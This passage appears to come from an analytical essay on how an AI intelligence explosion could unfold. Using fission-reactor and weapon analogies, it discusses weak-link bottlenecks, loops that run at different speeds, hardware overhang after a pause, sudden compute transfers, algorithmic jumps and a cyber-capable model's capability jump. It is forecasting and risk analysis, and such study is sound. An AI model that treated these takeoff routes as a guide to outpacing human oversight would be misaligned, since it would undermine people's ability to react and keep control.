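The open network moves from general AI to superintelligence in less than half the time the competing closed laboratories take, with 20% less research effort. The laboratories reach general AI first because they put in more effort, but sharing matters more after that. Regardless of the inputs, which are again illustrative, a company that measured only its internal feedback could correctly find that it was subcritical while the industry as a whole was not.

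### Weak links

Adding up the loops makes an explosion look easier. The main objection is that the economy depends on many kinds of work, and the slowest can hold back the rest. Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of research is the source of r, calls the slowest kinds weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but nobody is that much more productive. People still have to decide what to calculate and which hypotheses to test.

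In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. They use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, so more of one task can't easily make up for less of another. If the automated tasks account for a share s of costs, total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(3/7)

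Software makes up about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%, and with an elasticity of 0.5, by about 2%. Even infinite productivity at all cognitive work, assumed to be a third of output, would add less than 20% with an elasticity of 0.3.

The same formula gives reason to doubt the 20% threshold for hardware research. That threshold assumes f is a fixed exponent, so research effort keeps rising as computing power grows. With f at 0.2, ten doublings of computing power would quadruple research effort. But with an elasticity of 0.3, AI that did a fifth of the work could raise research effort by at most 10%, however fast it became.

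History also suggests caution about low thresholds. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, but economic growth did not take off. They obtained these shares by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call "heroic". This shows that a high share of automated tasks isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't refute Davidson and colleagues, whose thresholds concern AI that improves along with software and chips, rather than earlier kinds of automation.

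Jones and Tonetti don't rule out an explosion. In their model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across private business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If they improve as fast everywhere as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Their measure of the total feedback, which also has a threshold at 1, is 0.95 in the slower case and 2.06 in the faster one.

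Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's formula shows how fast that would have to be. With AI infinitely productive at its share of the work, the ceiling on total effort depends on the share that people still do:

| Human share of the work | Ceiling on total effort |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times |
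| 10% | 2.7 times |
| 1% | 7.2 times |
| 0.1% | 19 times |

To double the ceiling, AI has to cut the remaining human share about fivefold. Growth can still be explosive if the human share keeps shrinking quickly, because the ceiling then keeps rising, but the acceleration stops if the share stops shrinking at 10%.

Both groups find that growth can explode if automation reaches the last tasks, and they disagree more about the pace than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti base their pace on past automation, which for most of the period involved machines that could not do research. Recent evidence from AI companies suggests a faster pace in software research, but we can infer little from it about chip factories or the rest of the economy. The thresholds of 13% to 20% are best read as the amount of automation that would be enough if human work were easy to replace, and Jones and Tonetti give good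 reasons to think that it often isn't.

Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers, because production needs every link to hold while an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might do little for economic growth but still help someone hack the financial system.

### Loops that run at different speeds

A dominant eigenvalue above 1 doesn't show how soon growth will become fast. Diekmann and colleagues likewise distinguish an epidemic's R0, which is a number, from its speed, which is a rate. If nobody dies during the incubation period, making that period longer can greatly slow the outbreak without changing R0.

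In the two-technology example, a gain returned 1.2 times as large after passing through software and chips. If the software step takes three months and the chip step takes 21, each round trip takes two years. Even with unlimited research effort, a gain would need about 7.6 years to double. If both steps took three months, the eigenvalue would be the same, but a gain could double in less than two years.

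The loops with the lowest thresholds are also among the slowest. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, AI needs to do only a fifth of hardware research to make growth explosive, but each improvement has to wait for factories to adopt it and make new chips. Software research would have to be almost completely automated, but its improvements can feed back within months. Chips and revenue could therefore carry AI development past the overall threshold years before software could sustain acceleration alone, much as delayed neutrons carry a reactor past criticality while it is still subcritical on prompt neutrons alone.

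Forethought considers two sequences of this kind fairly plausible. In one, the software and chip design loops are too weak to accelerate progress without the chip production loop, so the explosion begins at about the pace of progress in 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In the other, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the chip loops later start a slower acceleration. During the lull, someone who watched only the software loop would wrongly conclude that the explosion was over.

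## Rapid assembly in fission weapons and sudden increases in AI scale

Chips and revenue would take years to move AI past the threshold. If something pushed it across much faster, a weapon would be a closer comparison than a reactor. Both use the same chain reaction, but a reactor's operators raise k in small, measured steps, while a weapon must go from below the threshold to well above it almost at once.

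### Why a weapon can't cross the threshold slowly

According to Smyth's 1945 history, stray neutrons are always present, so a chain reaction can start as soon as k passes 1. If it starts before k has risen far, the energy it releases pushes the material apart, which lowers k and stops the reaction with most of the energy unreleased. An earlier chapter, *Statement Of The Problem*, notes that proof of a chain reaction was therefore not proof that a bomb would work.

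Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory, ran into this problem in 1944 while working on a fairly simple way to assemble a plutonium weapon. That summer it became clear that reactor-made plutonium would react too early for the method to work. The laboratory gave up the method on 17 July, according to the Department of Energy's online history of the Manhattan Project. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the staff around an alternative that seemed unlikely to work at the time.

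The Chicago pile relied on the same physics as a fission weapon, but Fermi raised k slowly enough to measure the pile's response at every step.

The same difference would matter in AI research. Suppose its multiplication factor rises from 0.9 to 1.3 and each development cycle takes six months. If the factor rises by 0.05 per cycle, it reaches 1 after a year and 1.3 three years later, which leaves time for six measurements in between. If it rises all at once, gains are growing by 30% per cycle before anyone has finished the first measurement.

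### Computing power that changes hands

The scale of AI could rise suddenly if someone gave AI researchers a large stock of chips. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them is developed. The first such system would then soon have many copies.

The leading companies have room to expand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had 10% to 15%. But other companies were using the rest for recommendation systems, image generation and smaller language models, among other things. Supply was so tight in 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%.

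A sudden transfer of computing power would also speed up research by less than its size suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how AI companies divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, a company that raised the share of its chips used for capability research from a quarter to all of them would only double its research speed, and it would have no chips left for customers. If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, it would have had seven to ten times as many chips, and its research would have run about three times as fast.

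In both the standard model and Burtsev's, adding chips alone speeds up progress but does not take it past the threshold. A transfer of chips could abruptly raise the multiplication factor only if a chip shortage had been keeping it low.

Large transfers of computing power do happen. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI. The price, which also covers part of a second site, could reach $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million at the end of 2025. The contract therefore increased Anthropic's computing power by at most about 30%. By the square-root rule, a 30% increase would speed up research by 14% if Anthropic used the same share of its computing power for research as before.

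New construction is slower. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the largest data centres take about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that a company can enlarge its training runs faster than its stock of chips by giving training a bigger share of them. OpenAI also reallocated computing when it increased the share of its research computing spent on internal coding a hundredfold, though from a very small base.

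### The end of a pause

A pause in AI development could itself create an overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on improving AI. Hardware keeps getting better during the ban, so when it ends, companies can train much larger systems than before, and capability may jump back to its old trend. The essay finds no precedent for this in other technologies.

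The size of the leap depends on what continues during the ban. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. At that rate, the same budget would buy about 7.3 times as much computing after five years. But the computing power used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold a year, so a 7.3-fold leap equals only about 15 months of ordinary growth. The leap would be larger if companies kept adding data centres during the ban, and smaller if they lost interest in AI hardware. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that it would be smaller, because a pause would reduce investment in chips, chip factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field.

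AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a company that resumes larger training runs would return to its old rate of progress or catch up with where it would have been. The square-root rule gives an answer in between. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power doubles every six months, so under this rule research capacity doubles every year. If a company paused for the first year, it would restart at twice its original pace. A capability due in month 24 would arrive in about month 28, so the company would gradually make up eight of the twelve lost months.

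The danger of catching up after a pause depends partly on when the pause happens. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that runs some risk for every month it spends at each level of capability. A pause adds months at one level, but the laboratory then passes through later levels faster because it has more computing power. In the model's main example, a pause lowers the total risk if it starts before 12.8 months and raises it if it starts later. This assumes that moving twice as fast makes each month at most twice as risky. If it makes each month riskier than that, catching up could add risk even after an early pause. The paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that chips left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

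Some people have concluded that it is safer for AI development to keep pace with the hardware, because if the smartest AIs always needed a large share of the world's chips, no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of them. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a bad argument and say that racing ahead would be suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to align such AIs. The small numbers above also weaken the argument, since they suggest that progress would be somewhat faster after a pause, but not that capability would instantly return to its old trend.

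### A single algorithmic advance

Better algorithms can affect r directly, for instance by making AI more useful for research, so they are a more plausible source of an abrupt rise in the multiplication factor. But the largest known advances took effect gradually, because their benefit grew with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress may have looked steady because companies kept buying more computing power, rather than because researchers found new ideas at a regular rate.

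An advance of this kind could still cause a jump if it arrived before the chips needed to exploit it. In the extreme model from Cunningham and colleagues, capability is training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and software quality, A:

| | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| A = 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T at 100, a hundredfold increase in A does not change capability, but a tenfold increase in T then raises capability a hundredfold instead of tenfold. If researchers kept improving algorithms during a ban on large training runs, capability could therefore jump more when the ban ended than the growth in hardware alone would suggest.

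The clearest recent case of an abrupt change is the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves against four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best fit was a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily.

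Even this involved more than one change, because companies began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time. A faster rise in test scores also doesn't show that the multiplication factor rose.

### How large the jumps have been

To count as abrupt, a change in AI has to exceed a trend that is already steep. Training compute grows fivefold a year, which means it doubles every 5.2 months and has increased roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. A company that suddenly used ten times as much computing power for a training run would be about 17 months ahead of that trend.

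The best-documented jump in a dangerous ability is smaller, and it came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted access to in April 2026 because of its hacking skills. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put the model about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, so part of the jump happened between two versions of the same model.

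The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

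Seven months is significant because the leading models now gain about eight points in that time on Epoch AI's general capability index, which would have taken 16 months before reasoning models. Epoch AI also thinks that if Mythos-class models were widely available, people would probably have to fix software flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. A jump that is modest compared with the trend can therefore still overwhelm defences that improve more slowly.

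Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that its models' overall capability had begun to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited the gains it could identify to human research, with no significant help from AI. It did not publish the details because they are commercially sensitive. Todd suggests another possible cause, an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. In either case, the speedup was more like a burst from a pile's neutron source than a rise in k.

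History gives some reason to expect larger jumps to be rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites Grace, who found several technological jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress but concluded that the base rate for such jumps in AI is fairly low. The increase in explosive power in 1945 was far larger than a century's worth. One reason to expect few such jumps in AI is that it depends on many separate problems. If ten of them require equal amounts of computing and researchers cut the amount for one by a factor of ten, the total falls by only 9%. Researchers also tend to find the easiest large gains first.

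This base rate covers single advances, so it is weak evidence about a feedback loop. The DeepMind paper notes Yudkowsky's argument that returns could compound until progress looks like a sudden jump in calendar time, even if no single step is large.

### Where the comparison with a weapon fails

A chain reaction that starts too early ruins a fission weapon by scattering the material, whereas early feedback in AI adds to progress. METR estimates that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research, and the resulting better models are now available for the next round of research. A slow approach to the threshold therefore doesn't make an intelligence explosion fizzle, though it does give people time to react.

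The closest AI parallel to premature ignition is early systems using up some of the easiest improvements, which leaves fewer for a later intelligence explosion. An early accident might also lead governments to restrict AI, but that would require a decision, whereas a weapon's material flies apart on its own.

The comparison also breaks down over intent. Fissile material gets far above the critical threshold before the chain reaction disperses it only if people have designed a device for that purpose, and Los Alamos had to reorganise to achieve this with plutonium. A sudden increase in AI scale could come from ordinary business decisions. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 while demand for its products was growing rapidly, and neither side needed to want an intelligence explosion to sign the contract. Outsiders can see a deal of that size, but they are much less likely to see an algorithmic advance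 like the one Anthropic credits for Mythos Preview, which the company had good commercial reasons to keep secret.
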